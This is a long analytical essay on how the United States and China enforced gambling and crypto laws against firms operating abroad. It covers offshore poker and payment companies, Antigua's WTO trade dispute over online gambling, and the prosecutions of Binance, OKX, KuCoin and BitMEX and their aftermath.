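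PartyGaming and Sportingbet left the American market even though they earned about 78% and 62% of their revenue there, according to International Business Times' *Online gaming in crisis over U.S. ban*. Their people and money were more exposed than those of private companies, because a listed company publishes its accounts and its directors' names and needs banks and investors that often have American business of their own. Carruthers had also recently been arrested at an airport, as had Sportingbet's former chairman, Peter Dicks, whom police in New York detained on a warrant from Louisiana. New York's governor declined to send Dicks there, but CBS News' *Online Gambling Knows When To Fold 'Em* describes the two arrests as looming over the companies' decisions.

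The law itself also mattered. 888 Holdings said in its stock exchange announcement of October 2, 2006 that the law was the first federal measure to deal explicitly with internet gambling and that it resolved some uncertainty about jurisdiction. Before then, companies could tell investors that the Wire Act might not apply to them.

Private companies could keep serving Americans through intermediaries because they had no public shareholders to alarm and their owners could avoid travelling to the United States. Some of the listed companies' business passed to them. Sportingbet sold its American sports betting and casino operations for $1 to Jazette Enterprises, an Antiguan company that took on 500 staff and promised to keep the structure in place, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sportingbet sells US business for one dollar*. One of the sites, Sportsbook.com, announced that it was "now in private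 hands" and open as usual, according to Silicon Republic's *Dublin-based web casino closes US operations*.

Companies that left the American market were still liable for what they had done there. PartyGaming later agreed to pay $105 million, and Associated Press (2010) reported that Sportingbet would forfeit $33 million for taking American bets before the sale.

### NETeller and the payment companies

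A stock market listing was evidently not enough to make a company obey American law. NETeller, a payment company on the Isle of Man, was also listed in London, but it didn't leave the American market. It told investors in its 2004 prospectus that its conduct broke American law, and they bought the shares anyway. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Isle of Man-Based Internet Payment Company NETeller PLC Admits Criminal Wrongdoing* (2007), reports that NETeller and its predecessors handled more than $10 billion in gambling payments for American customers.

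In January 2007 American authorities arrested NETeller's two founders, Stephen Lawrence and John Lefebvre, and the company stopped serving American gamblers. It forfeited $136 million, agreed to return about $94 million to American customers and accepted a monitor for at least eighteen months. The founders pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit another $100 million. Because many gambling sites used NETeller for payments, the arrests disrupted more of the trade than closing a single bookmaker would have.

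A Canadian competitor, Optimal Group, says it stopped processing these payments on the day the 2006 Act took effect. American Banker's *Optimal Group To Forfeit $19.2 Million In Gaming Proceeds* reports that the company later forfeited $19.2 million.

### Poker sites, false shops and seized addresses

PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker kept their American players. Three days after the Act took effect, Absolute Poker announced that "the U.S. Congress has no control over" its payments. But American banks were mostly unwilling to handle them. Prosecutors alleged in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011) that the companies disguised the money as payments to hundreds of fake online shops selling things like jewelry and golf balls. When banks found and closed these accounts, the companies turned to small banks in financial trouble.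 The vice chairman of one in Utah allegedly agreed to process poker payments for a $10 million investment in the bank, and asked for a $20,000 bonus.

The payment law had made the business harder to run without stopping it, and had pushed the companies into more serious crimes. The maximum sentence for running an illegal gambling business was five years, compared with thirty for conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Lying to banks is also a crime almost everywhere, which makes it easier to request a suspect's extradition.

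On April 15, 2011, prosecutors announced charges against eleven people. A court froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government seized five web addresses. It could seize the addresses wherever the servers were, because all five ended in .com and an American company, Verisign, keeps the master list of those addresses.

Five days later, PokerStars and Full Tilt agreed to stop real-money play in the United States, and the government let them use their main domain names again. *United States Enters Domain-Name Use Agreements With Two Online Poker Companies* (2011) records that they could keep serving players elsewhere while a monitor checked that Americans stayed out. The agreement was good for PokerStars, which had a large lawful business to protect.

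Full Tilt was in much worse financial condition, owing players around the world about $390 million with about $60 million in the bank. Under a settlement that prosecutors announced in July 2012, PokerStars forfeited $547 million and repaid the $184 million that Full Tilt owed to foreign players. In return, PokerStars acquired Full Tilt's assets, so the $731 million total was partly payment for a rival's business. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

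PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg, a Canadian and Israeli citizen who lived on the Isle of Man, remained free until Swiss police arrested him in June 2019. He at first appealed against extradition, then surrendered to American agents in January 2020 and pleaded guilty that March. All eleven defendants had then admitted guilt, according to the same prosecutors' *PokerStars Founder Pleads Guilty*. The judge fined him $30,000 and imposed no further prison time, Brush (2020) reports in *PokerStars Founder Avoids More Jail Time After Plea*.

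### What prosecutors reached

| Target | Start of the conduct | Arrest of an owner or chief executive | End of service to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Sports Exchange | 1996 | March 1998, after 1–2 years | Continued after Cohen's conviction |
| BetOnSports | 1993, Kaplan's arrest in New York | July 2006, after 13 years | August 2006, after 13 years |
| NETeller | 1999 | January 2007, after 7–8 years | January 2007, after 7–8 years |
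| PokerStars | October 2006, the payments law | June 2019, after 12 years and 8 months | April 2011, after 4 years and 6 months |

The starting dates are debatable. Counting from PokerStars' opening in about 2001 would add five years to both of its delays. Kaplan did not go offshore immediately in 1993, and prosecutors began investigating BetOnSports only in 2001, according to the Washington Examiner's *BetOnSports.com founder gets 4-plus years* (2009).

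Most of the delay came before prosecutors acted. After they arrested executives or seized web addresses, BetOnSports, NETeller and PokerStars all stopped serving Americans within about six weeks. Cohen's company, whose other partners were safe in Antigua, did not. A company could also comply long before the person in charge was arrested, as PokerStars did.

The government collected about $980 million in forfeitures and payments from PokerStars, NETeller and its founders, PartyGaming, Sportingbet, Optimal and Kaplan, and another $50 million from Scheinberg's son. But prosecutors estimated the illegal proceeds of the three poker companies alone at about $3 billion.

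### The sites that replaced them

Offshore gambling itself proved much harder to reduce. When the leading poker company left in 2006, the three that stayed became the largest in the American market. Prosecutors forced those three out five years later, but offshore gambling sites still take American customers. IMGL Magazine (2026) reports that these sites advertise even in states that have not legalised sports betting or online casinos.

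States now pursue some offshore betting sites themselves, and their orders can protect one state without closing the site. In May 2024 Michigan's gambling regulator ordered Bovada, one of the best-known sites, to stop serving the state. Bovada withdrew from Michigan but continued to take players elsewhere in the United States.

The most quoted estimates of illegal betting come from the American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos and wants tougher action against their illegal competitors. Americans placed about $84 billion in illegal sports bets in a year, nearly 33% of the total and down from 40% in 2022, according to the association's 2025 figures in Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*. Yardbarker gives the illegal share as 24%, down from 36%, probably referring to operators' revenue. Both figures include street bookmakers,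 so the offshore share must be lower.

Illegal sports bets rose by about $20 billion over the same period, but their share of the market fell because legal betting grew faster. Illegal online casinos took an estimated $18.6 billion a year, up nearly 38% since 2022, and only eight states allow online casinos. This fits the British evidence that leakage is worst where customers have no legal supplier.

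Another report, described in *US offshore gambling growth outpacing legal sites, report says*, argues that legalisation has enlarged online gambling without displacing illegal sites. It puts Americans' online gambling losses at $125.6 billion in 2025, with 77%, or about $97 billion, going to unregulated operators. That is roughly four times the association's combined figure for illegal sports betting and online casinos. The definitions differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. *‘Completely Made Up Numbers’* points out that offshore operators don't share their data, and that the legal industry uses its own estimate to lobby for more legal betting.

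In 2006, researchers at Nottingham Business School expected online betting sites to win about $15.5 billion worldwide that year, about half of it from Americans. The American share, nearly $8 billion, is about $12 billion at 2025 prices. The association's current estimate for illegal online casinos alone is about 50% higher, though the comparison is rough. Illegal gambling might have grown even more without the prosecutions, but other companies replaced most of those they removed.

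## Antigua's trade case against the United States

Most governments that hosted offshore betting sites left them alone, but Antigua and Barbuda took the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It filed the complaint, known as dispute DS285, in March 2003, five years after American prosecutors charged Jay Cohen and other operators based there. Antigua won the case, but more than twenty years later the two governments still haven't settled it. A state trying to enforce a rule against a business abroad has to allow for this kind of resistance, because the host state may see the business as a legitimate export industry.

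### What Antigua had to lose

Antigua built up online gambling to replace falling income from tourism, according to Antigua.news (2023). Hurricanes had hurt tourism in the late 1990s. Antigua had 32 licensed online casinos, which employed 1,000 people and brought in about $130 million a year, according to a 2007 news story, *Antigua takes U.S. to task over online gambling*. Antigua's economy produced about $900 million in 2005.

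The business had once been much larger, though nobody knows by how much. Consultants whose data Antigua used put the sites' revenue at $2.4 billion in 2001, then cut their figures for 2000–2002 by a quarter to a third. Antigua estimated that at least 80% of the revenue came from Americans. Much of the money never reached the island because the foreign owners kept it in banks abroad. A host state gains mainly from wages, fees and local spending, so it usually has less at stake than the firms it shelters.

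### How a trade agreement came to cover betting

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the WTO treaty on services such as banking and tourism. Each member has a schedule, which lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers. If it writes "None" beside a service, it promises to impose no limits on foreign access to that market.

In its 1994 schedule of trade commitments, the United States wrote "None" under limits on market access for "other recreational services (except sporting)". The entry didn't mention gambling, but Antigua argued that it covered gambling. If it did, the United States had promised to let Antiguan sites take bets from Americans, and a ban broke that promise by setting a quota of zero. The Office of the US Trade Representative has always said that any such promise was a drafting accident, and its *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007) attributes it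 to "imprecision in the drafting" of the schedule.

A government can break such a promise with a law that is necessary to protect public morals or public order, but it must not apply that law in a way that discriminates unfairly or serves as disguised protection for local firms.

### Winning on horse racing

A WTO panel ruled for Antigua in November 2004. It found that the United States had committed to opening its gambling market and that three federal laws and the laws of four states broke that commitment. It also rejected the US defence that the laws protected public morals. Both sides appealed.

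The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, ruled in April 2005. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the court agreed that the commitment covered gambling, but it set aside the findings on state laws because Antigua hadn't properly made its case against them. It also accepted that the three federal laws, including the Wire Act, were necessary to protect public morals or public order.

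The American defence failed only on the second test. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races remotely. The United States couldn't show that its ban applied to those companies as well as to foreign ones.

Antigua claimed victory, but Gambling and the Law (2005) called the decision "a big win for the U.S." and said federal law needed only a small change. That reading has held up well. The United States could comply by opening horse betting to foreign companies or by banning remote horse betting at home. Antigua accepted that a complete ban might count as compliance, even though this would have left Antiguan sites with no American customers.

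The United States did neither by its deadline of April 3, 2006. Instead, it argued that remote betting on horses across state lines was already illegal, as its Justice Department had long maintained. A second panel rejected this argument in March 2007. While that panel was at work, Congress passed the 2006 law against gambling payments.

### Withdrawing the promise

In May 2007 the United States announced that it would remove gambling from its schedule of GATS commitments. GATS allows this, but the withdrawing state must negotiate with any member that claims to be harmed and offer access to other services as compensation.

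By December 17 the United States had reached agreements with Canada, the European Union and Japan. It made commitments on warehousing, private technical testing, private research and development, and outgoing international letters. It probably conceded little, since USTR described these as promises to "maintain" open markets. The United States mostly gave up the option of closing those markets later.

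Antigua didn't agree to terms. American officials called it the only member still blocking the withdrawal, according to *U.S.: Antigua and Barbuda has made resolving WTO gambling dispute difficult*, Antigua News Room's reprint of a trade journal's report from December 2023. Antigua's ambassador, Ronald Sanders, had earlier denied blocking anything and said his government was protecting its rights.

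### How $3.4 billion became $21 million

The WTO can let the winner of a dispute suspend some of its own obligations to the loser, up to the value of the trade the winner has lost, but it can't fine the loser. Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year. In its statement to the three arbitrators (USTR's *United States*, 2007), the United States put the loss at no more than $0.5 million and pointed out that Antigua's figure was nearly four times the size of Antigua's entire economy.

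Both sides accepted the basic method, which was to compare Antigua's actual exports with what it would have exported if the United States had complied on time. Because the United States had not complied, the arbitrators had to assume how it would have done so. The WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators' decision, shows how much depended on that assumption.

Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its whole remote gambling market. Its main calculation then went as follows:

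- Antiguan sites had 21% of the world's remote gambling revenue in 2003, and would have kept that share until 2012.
- The loss in each year is 21% of the world total, minus what the sites actually earned or were likely to earn.
- Each dollar lost costs the economy $1.41, because gambling companies and their staff spend money locally. Antigua borrowed this multiplier from tourism in Barbados.
- A discount of 9.38% a year converts later losses into 2007 money, and the average gives the annual claim.

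The United States assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races.

| Assumed form of compliance | Basis of the estimate | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| All remote gambling opened | Antigua keeps its 2003 market share | $3.45 billion |
| All remote gambling opened | Revenue stays at its 2001 level, then grows by 8.7% a year from 2007 | $2.4 billion |
| All remote gambling opened | Revenue stays at its 2001 level throughout | $1.6 billion |
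| Only horse racing opened | The arbitrators' calculation | $21 million |
| Only horse racing opened | The American calculation | At most $0.5 million |
| Remote gambling banned for American companies too | Antigua would have had no access | Zero |

The arbitrators didn't consider a complete ban further because neither side had asked them to use it. Two of the three chose the horse-racing scenario. They reasoned that the United States had defended its ban on moral grounds throughout, that the Appellate Body had accepted those grounds, and that the defence had failed only because of horse racing. They therefore found it unreasonable for Antigua to assume that the United States would have opened everything.

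Suppose an island loses $600 million a year because a larger country bans its betting sites, and 5% of that loss is from bets on horses. The island's measured loss depends on the assumed remedy, even though its sites have lost the same customers in each case. The loss is $600 million if the larger country would open its whole market, $30 million if it would open only horse betting, and zero if it would ban all betting sites, including its own.

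The third arbitrator thought Antigua's assumption reasonable. The Appellate Body had found that the laws as a whole were unjustified, not just their treatment of horse racing, and other countries with similar moral concerns had opened their markets. It was also unclear how the United States could reconcile protecting public morals with allowing remote bets on horses. This is a strong objection, because the United States broke the rules and then benefited from a limited form of compliance that it had never adopted.

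Even so, Antigua probably would not have gotten $3.4 billion. The dissenting arbitrator noted that opening the whole market would also have let in American competitors, which would have reduced Antigua's share. The revenue data were poor, and Antigua kept no official records of how much gambling took place on its sites. American officials asked how a supposedly well-regulated industry could handle more money than the country's whole economy without the government tracking it.

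### A licence to copy American films

A state normally retaliates in the same area of trade as the violation, and the United States argued that Antigua imported enough services to retaliate that way. But restricting those imports would have hurt Antiguans more than American companies. The arbitrators instead let Antigua suspend intellectual property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. In effect, Antigua could let people copy American films, music and software without paying the owners.

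In January 2013, the WTO formally authorised Antigua to suspend its protection of US intellectual property. According to Managing IP's *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights*, Antigua could now open its own "internationally-approved pirate site". CARICOM, the organisation of Caribbean states, reported that the United States had warned that the move might further damage trade relations.

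The right was hard to use. Antigua would have had to value the copied works to stay under the limit. Other WTO members still had to protect American copyright, so Antigua couldn't freely export the copies. USTR also warned that legalised piracy would scare away foreign investors. The warning was self-serving but plausible, since Antigua wanted to attract internet businesses.

Antigua has threatened several times to use the right but has not done so. In July 2015 the two governments promised to move to a settlement "as expeditiously as possible", according to USTR's *Joint Press Statement from the United States* (2015). Talks failed again in 2016. Palmedo, who runs a website on intellectual property at American University, reports that Antigua then announced it would suspend copyright by the end of that year, but the deadline passed without a suspension. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By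 Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reports that Sanders repeated the threat in September 2017 but said Antigua had held back out of regard for American copyright owners. By December 2023 Antigua was calling suspension its "nuclear option" and acknowledging that it would probably cause significant economic and political harm.

### Offers and unpaid claims

The two sides disagree about who prevented a settlement. American officials say they made good-faith offers in 2008, 2013 and 2016, and that Antigua responded by demanding tens and then hundreds of millions of dollars in cash. Sanders said the American offer was worth less than $2 million, which would not have covered the cost of bringing the case.

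By 2018 Sanders put Antigua's losses at $315 million, or $21 million for each of the 15 years since the complaint. The arbitrators measured losses only from April 2006, which would give about $250 million. The WTO authorised retaliation but did not order the United States to pay, so neither total is strictly a debt, although news reports often call it one.

In January 2025 Lionel Hurst, chief of staff to Antigua's prime minister, said a settlement might take almost "another generation". The Jamaica Observer quotes him calling the United States "still our most important trading partner", which helps explain why Antigua never retaliated. Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it for destroying its gaming* reports that officials then put the amount owed at around $500 million. Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026) reports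 that the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026.

### What the case changed

The WTO case helped the betting companies very little. American prosecutors kept bringing charges, and Cohen's partners, who had stayed in Antigua, would have been just as safe there without the case.

The case did have consequences for the United States, which made commitments to Canada, Europe and Japan and faced years of criticism. In 2023 groups representing African, Caribbean and Pacific countries spoke in support of Antigua, as did India, Bangladesh and South Africa. At another meeting no country spoke for the United States, according to WIC News' *Antiuga and Barbuda confronts USA over trade dispute*. But the criticism hasn't changed American policy under presidents of either party.

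The American position also has some merit. The Appellate Body agreed that the gambling laws protected public morals, and the United States had been prosecuting operators under them for years before Antigua complained. Antigua had encouraged an industry aimed at American customers, knowing the business was illegal in the United States. Sanders's best reply was that the United States kept foreign gambling companies out while domestic ones thrived.

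A small host state would find it even harder to win such a case now. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for six years, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the latest refusal. The Appellate Body now has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it.

### Host states with more to bargain with

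In a dispute over cotton subsidies, Brazil won a similar right to suspend American intellectual property protections. According to Sanders, the United States settled that dispute with more than $440 million in cash, under agreements reached in 2010 and 2014. American companies sell far more in Brazil than in Antigua, so they would have lost more if Brazil had used that right. Canada, the European Union and Japan also got compensation within seven months of the American decision to withdraw the gambling commitment. They had not won a separate ruling against the United States, but it could not easily ignore them as trading partners.

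Antigua had almost none of these advantages. In a 2018 speech to the United Nations, Prime Minister Gaston Browne said that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than Antigua's and that the WTO could not enforce its own rulings (WIC News, *Browne*, 2018). A host state would do better if it had a large market, sold something the home state couldn't easily buy elsewhere, or depended less on the home state for trade.

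The host state would be in an even stronger position if its own government or companies wanted the product. Antigua's gambling sites depended on American customers. If the host state is willing to pay for the relocated work, the home state can't stop the work just by closing its own market.

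## Crypto exchanges that left China and the states that reached them

Unlike Antigua's betting sites, which stayed in Antigua, the crypto exchanges that left China after September 2017 kept changing countries, and the largest, Binance, eventually stopped naming a headquarters. Which states can reach a firm like that depends less on its registered address than on who has power over its customers, banks and founders. China had power over some of the founders, but the United States had many of the best customers and controlled access to the dollar.

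### What China banned in 2017

A crypto exchange is a website where people trade digital currencies such as bitcoin. Most exchanges also hold their customers' coins, so they combine some functions of a bank and a stock exchange. Binance raised money in 2017 through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a company sells the public a new digital coin, often before its product exists.

On September 4, 2017, China's central bank and six other government bodies ordered all coin offerings to stop that day (China Law & Practice, *Legislation roundup*, 2017). They also barred trading platforms from exchanging coins for yuan or any other official currency. The central bank had examined many of the "white papers" in which companies described their coins. It concluded that more than 90% of the offerings might involve illegal fundraising or fraud, a source told Caixin Global (*China Claws Back at Cryptocurrencies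 With Ban on Initial Coin Offerings*, 2017). Fewer than 1% had put the money they raised into an actual project.

Within days, news outlets reported a plan to close every bitcoin exchange in the country (Conventus Law, 2017). Officials in Beijing told exchange executives to stay in the city while they wound up the business, and the big exchanges stopped yuan trading by the end of October. The order covered activities within mainland China (Simmons & Simmons, *Initial coin offerings regulated in China*, 2017), but a website can serve Chinese customers from anywhere.

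### Binance's search for a host state

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen born in China, had launched Binance from Shanghai less than eight weeks before the ban. Its customers traded digital currencies for each other rather than for yuan, so it had little Chinese banking to unwind when it moved to Japan.

Japan required exchanges to register before serving its residents. In March 2018 its financial regulator publicly warned Binance for operating without registration, and Binance announced that it was moving to Malta, whose government was courting crypto companies. In February 2020 Malta's regulator said it had not licensed Binance and did not supervise it. After that, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, declined to name a headquarters.

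These moves took Binance away from regulators who wanted to supervise its offices, but it still wanted customers in the countries it had left. It bought a registered Japanese exchange in 2022 and opened a licensed service in Japan in August 2023, more than five years after the warning. Japan had failed to keep Binance's offices in the country, but it later got some compliance because Binance wanted Japanese customers.

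Zhao now lives in Abu Dhabi. A profile republished by FintecDaily, *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026), describes years of moving between countries in search of a legal framework flexible enough for his appetite for risk and growth, and suggests that Abu Dhabi may be the ideal base.

### The other exchanges

OKX and Huobi grew out of Beijing exchanges founded in 2013. KuCoin's Chinese founders launched it in the month of the ban, so it had hardly any business in China to move.

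| Exchange | Where it went | Whom it served |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | Japan, Malta, then no declared headquarters | Customers worldwide, with Americans the largest group |
| OKX (then OKEx) | Malta, with a company in the Seychelles | Officially no Americans, but in practice many |
| Huobi (now HTX) | Singapore, with a company in the Seychelles | Mainly customers in Asia, including mainland China until the end of 2021 |
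| KuCoin | A company in the Seychelles | More than 30 million customers, including about 1.5 million registered in the United States |

The exchanges mostly used the Seychelles to register companies. Few of their customers lived there, and prosecutors elsewhere could bring a case against a Seychelles company without waiting for the islands' government to act.

### What China achieved

China closed the domestic exchanges in about two months, far faster than the United States dealt with any offshore betting company. The ban mostly worked if its aim was to stop Chinese companies from openly selling dubious coins to the public at home.

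China also kept power over founders who stayed in the country. On October 16, 2020, OKX suspended all withdrawals. It said that someone who held the private keys needed to release customers' coins was helping the police with an investigation and was out of contact. Chinese media identified the person as OKX's founder, Star Xu. Withdrawals resumed almost six weeks later.

Chinese police had therefore disrupted a Seychelles company's business around the world by questioning one man. It's unclear how far the investigation concerned the exchange itself, so the episode is better evidence of what China could do than of a plan to enforce the ban. The police could do this because the exchange depended on someone in China. They had no similar power over Zhao, who had left and had a Canadian passport.

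Customers were a bigger problem. In September 2021, four years after the ban, ten Chinese bodies wrote in the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* that trading had been "on the rise recently". They reported this even though the authorities had every reason to prefer a better result. China also shut down bitcoin mining that year.

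The 2021 notice declared it illegal for a foreign exchange to serve residents of China online. It made the exchange's staff in China liable, along with anyone who knew, or should have known, what the exchange was doing and still advertised for it, processed its payments or gave it technical support. Banks could not open accounts for crypto businesses, and officials were to shut down their websites and apps. Britain had taken much the same approach to the radio ships in 1967.

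Huobi responded by closing its mainland Chinese accounts by the end of 2021, giving up a large part of its original market. Its founder, Leon Li, sold control of the company the following year. Mainland residents could still use a VPN and trade with each other for yuan outside the exchange. In August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that users in China had traded about $90 billion on Binance in a single month, making China its largest market. Binance replied that its website was blocked in China. Both statements can be true, because a VPN can get users past the block.

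### Why American law applied to Binance

American law applied to Binance because it had American customers, although it was never an American company and had fled China, not the United States. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, Garland argued that serving Americans made Binance "a U.S. financial institution", which had to register with the Treasury and run an effective programme against money laundering. Such a programme includes checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions.

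For years, Binance let people trade after giving only an email address, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). It never filed a suspicious activity report with the Treasury.

Sanctions law gave prosecutors a second way to reach Binance. Suppose a customer in Ohio offers to sell one bitcoin for $30,000 and a customer in Tehran offers to buy at that price. Binance's software pairs them automatically, and the American has traded with someone in Iran, which American sanctions forbid. Binance admitted that it knew its system would do this and chose not to prevent it. From January 2018 to May 2022, it caused more than $898 million in trades between users in the United States and Iran.

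In June 2019 Binance announced it would block Americans and open Binance.US, a separate, registered exchange for them. It then quietly tried to keep its biggest American customers, who supplied much of the trading volume that attracted other customers. Staff phoned them and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they were outside the United States, and executives planned to help them open new accounts through offshore companies.

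The scheme was visible in Binance's internal figures. More than a year after the announcement, a monthly report listed 16% of registered users as American. The next report had no American category, but it put about 17% of users under a new label, "UNKWN", for unknown. Zhao had written in a 2019 chat that Binance would not have become so big if it had blocked Americans from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

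### Zhao's decision to plead guilty

DL News' *Binance $4.3bn fine caps years-long tussle with regulators, Department of Justice* (2023) describes how US authorities pursued Binance. New York's attorney general referred Binance to the state's financial regulator in September 2018, and by May 2021 the Justice Department was investigating possible crimes. In February 2023 Binance suspended dollar transfers for its international customers. Five days later, New York's regulator ordered the company Paxos to stop issuing a Binance-branded coin tied to the dollar. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, sued Binance in March, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in June.

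Zhao was still free after all this, living in the United Arab Emirates, which had no extradition treaty with the United States. He could probably have stayed there for years, but he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty in person on November 21, 2023, a few weeks after a New York jury convicted the founder of the rival exchange FTX.

The plea let Binance stay in business and Zhao remain its majority owner. A fugitive founder would have put both at risk, because banks, other regulators and large trading firms would have had good reason to avoid the company. The United States reached Zhao mainly because he owned a valuable business that needed to operate lawfully. Jay Cohen's betting partners in Antigua had much less to gain by returning to the United States.

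Under the settlement:

- Binance forfeited about $2.51 billion and paid a fine of about $1.81 billion, for a total of $4.32 billion.
- It agreed to leave the American market completely, apart from the separate Binance.US.
- It accepted a monitor chosen by the Justice Department for three years and another chosen by the Treasury for five.
- It had to go back through past transactions and report suspicious ones.
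- Zhao resigned as chief executive and paid a $50 million fine.

The Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion of the total towards Binance's settlements with other agencies, so adding up the penalties each agency announced overstates the combined amount. In April 2024 a judge sentenced Zhao to four months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for three years.

The total was about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit that Binance made from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. But those users also helped Binance become the world's largest exchange, and it kept that position. FintecDaily's profile puts Zhao's fortune at $114 billion. Another founder might conclude from those numbers that operating without permission and settling later had been the better strategy.

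### OKX, KuCoin and BitMEX

OKX officially barred American customers from 2017, but it sponsored the Tribeca Film Festival in New York and looked for customers there. It knew people could get around its block with a VPN. According to the Justice Department's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, an employee told one potential American customer in 2023 to "just put a random country" on the identity form. American customers traded more than $1 trillion on OKX between 2018 and early 2024, and a single firm accounted for most of it.

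In February 2025 OKX's Seychelles company pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business. It agreed to pay more than $504 million and to retain a consultant until February 2027 to help it keep Americans out. In The Standard's *OKX to pay US500m after guilty plea for crypto crime*, the company's lawyer stressed that there was no money-laundering charge and that the company was only "one of many OKX affiliates".

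KuCoin did not require customers to identify themselves until 2023, and its staff said so on social media, even to people who had said they were in the United States. The Justice Department's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge* reports that KuCoin earned about $184.5 million in fees from American users. In January 2025 the exchange agreed to forfeit that amount, pay a fine of $112.9 million and leave the American market for at least two years. Prosecutors had charged its founders, Chun Gan and Ke Tang, in March 2024 while both were still at large, and later agreed to defer the case for two years. The founders forfeited about $2.7 million each and gave up any role in running the exchange.

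BitMEX is a useful comparison because it wasn't fleeing the Chinese ban. Arthur Hayes, an American, and two partners launched it in 2014 through a Seychelles company, with offices in Hong Kong. It pioneered the perpetual swap, a contract with no expiry date that lets people bet on a coin's price with borrowed money. BitMEX agreed in an August 2021 court order to pay $100 million for serving Americans without the required registrations (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cahill Discusses How Digital-Asset Perpetual Contracts Came Onshore*, 2026). The three founders pleaded guilty in 2022, and none went to prison.

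| Exchange | Start of the conduct | Plea or court order | Delay | Company's penalty | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | July 2017 | November 2023 | 6 years and 4 months | $4.3 billion | Zhao served four months |
| KuCoin | September 2017 | January 2025 | 7 years and 4 months | $297 million | Two left management; prosecution deferred |
| OKX | 2018 | February 2025 | About 7 years | $504 million | Not charged in this case |
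| BitMEX | November 2014 | August 2021 | 6 years and 9 months | $100 million | Three pleaded guilty |

The United States took about as long to reach BitMEX as it did to reach the exchanges that had left China, which suggests that the exchanges' repeated moves did not cause the delay. Binance had been operating for nearly four years before news of a criminal investigation came out, and the case then took another two and a half years. Uncertainty about how old financial laws applied to a new kind of business probably caused some of the early delay.

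The four companies also paid without the United States having to search for assets in the Seychelles. Like PokerStars, they wanted to settle because each had a large business outside the United States to protect. An exchange that handled only criminal money would have had no such business and little reason to settle.

### The pardons

In March 2025 President Donald Trump pardoned the three founders of BitMEX and its parent company, which a judge had fined another $100 million two months earlier. The SEC dropped its case against Binance in May, and in October Trump pardoned Zhao.

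Zhao had served the sentence before the pardon. The pardon cleared the conviction, which could have hurt Zhao's chances with regulators in other countries, but left Binance's own guilty plea and penalty in place.

The White House described Zhao's prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency, while critics saw his pardon as a trade of favours. Members of Congress led by Casten and Meeks (2026) wrote to the Justice Department, the Treasury and the two monitors, citing reports that Binance had written the code for a digital dollar issued by World Liberty Financial, a crypto company backed by Trump's family. They also noted that an Abu Dhabi fund had used the coin to invest $2 billion in Binance. These ties are an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't prove that anyone exchanged the pardon for business.

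In either case, the pardons make prosecution less of a deterrent to future founders. A founder who expects a friendlier president within a few years has more reason to stay abroad and wait, or to accept a short sentence and hope for a pardon afterwards.

### What happened to the monitors

A monitor lets a state see inside a foreign company that it could not otherwise inspect. Binance's two monitors started work in 2024, but by September 2025 the company was in talks to end the Justice Department's monitorship early, Bloomberg reported in *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). The department had already ended the monitorship of the mining company Glencore and dropped a requirement for one at Boeing. In April 2026 a senator was still asking whether Binance's monitors were active (Weiss, *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*, 2026).

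By then, news organisations had reported that Binance let $1.7 billion move from accounts tied to Chinese clients to wallets linked to Iran-backed groups, and that it suspended or fired the investigators who flagged the transfers. Binance says the dismissals were unrelated to those findings. Casten and Meeks also cited reports that Binance had blocked many of the Treasury monitor's requests, and asked whether all American users had left the main exchange. In May, the Treasury asked Binance for records and staff interviews, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

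The Justice Department's monitor was still in place in September 2026, when Daodu (2026), in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, gave its expiry date as May 2027. Prosecutors in Manhattan had filed a claim that month for $61 million that they linked to sales of Iranian oil. They say two Chinese companies moved money through Binance accounts as part of a network of wallets that handled more than $1.5 billion. Binance's own review found that about $126 million eventually reached wallets linked to Iran. The $1.5 billion and $126 million figures may differ partly because not all the money that passed through the network necessarily ended up in Iran.

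Binance told McKay (2026), in *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions*, that it has a zero-tolerance policy on sanctions violations. In October the head of the Justice Department's criminal division confirmed a review of whether Binance was complying with its 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Binance in the new investigation.

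The United States clearly reached Binance's money and, for a time, its founder, but how far it changed the company's conduct is less clear. Prosecutors still have some influence, because Binance risks new charges if it breaks its plea agreement. The Treasury can also demand another $150 million that it suspended in 2023.

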